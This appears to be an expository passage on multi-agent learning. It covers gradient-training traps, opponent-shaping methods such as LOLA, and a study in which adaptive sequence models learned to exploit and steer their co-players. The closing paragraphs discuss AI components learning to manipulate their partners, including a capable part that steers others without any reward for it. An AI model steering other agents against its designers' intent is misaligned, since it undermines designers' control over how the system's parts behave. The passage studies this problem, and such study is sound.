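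Gradient training can end in the same trap. If p and q are the parts' probabilities of choosing 1, the shared payoff is (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2pq, and its slope in p is 3q − 1. When both probabilities start at 0.2, both slopes are −0.4, and the parts learn to choose 0. The pair passes the single-function test throughout, since both parts are trained to increase the same payoff. A single network that adjusted p and q by gradient steps from the same starting point would also learn to choose 0, so merging the parts would not solve the problem by itself.

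The outcome changes if each part assumes that the other will play a best response to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. Each part then expects a payoff of 1 from choosing 0 and 2 from choosing 1, so both choose 1. If their beliefs about each other's goals are accurate, the two parts behave exactly like the single maximizer, and the simple model becomes a strong abstraction.

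A part has to anticipate the other's learning far enough ahead. At p = q = 0.2, LOLA's extra term for p is 3 × (−0.4) × η, which is also negative. A single training step by the other part would lead toward 0, so looking only one step ahead pushes p more strongly toward the trap.

Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper, which learned from several of its opponent's updates, did escape a similar trap. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With one shaper in the pair, every run ended with both players hunting stag and earning about 3.96.

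Anticipation helps the parts coordinate in these games because the same outcome is best for all of them. In the resource example, however, if both parts reasoned as first movers, each would choose 6 and neither would earn anything.

### What a block can guarantee

Blocking the gradient between two components, as designers do between an actor and a critic, stops training from rewarding one for influencing the other through that path. Training may still reward the same influence through another path.

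In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, using learning rules with no term for the other player's updates. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The models had to identify the kind of opponent from the moves alone, so they learned to adapt within a 100-round game without any change to their parameters.

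This ability made them exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze one adaptive model and trained another against it, the second learned to push the first into cooperating on unfair terms. Two such exploiters, trained against each other, pushed each other toward cooperation. The learners ended up cooperating when they trained against the full mixture of opponents, but defected if they trained only against each other or if the researchers identified each opponent at the start.

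The gradient through the opponent's training step was still blocked, but the opponent now adapted during the game, where ordinary reinforcement learning gives credit for influencing it. A designer who wants a part not to steer its partners therefore has to consider how much they can adapt before the reward arrives, as well as which gradients the code blocks. A short episode or a partner that cannot adapt within it would leave less opportunity for a part to learn steering this way. Neither would rule out the possibility that Wei Dai raised, because a capable part might already have a goal that leads it to steer its partners without any reward for doing so.
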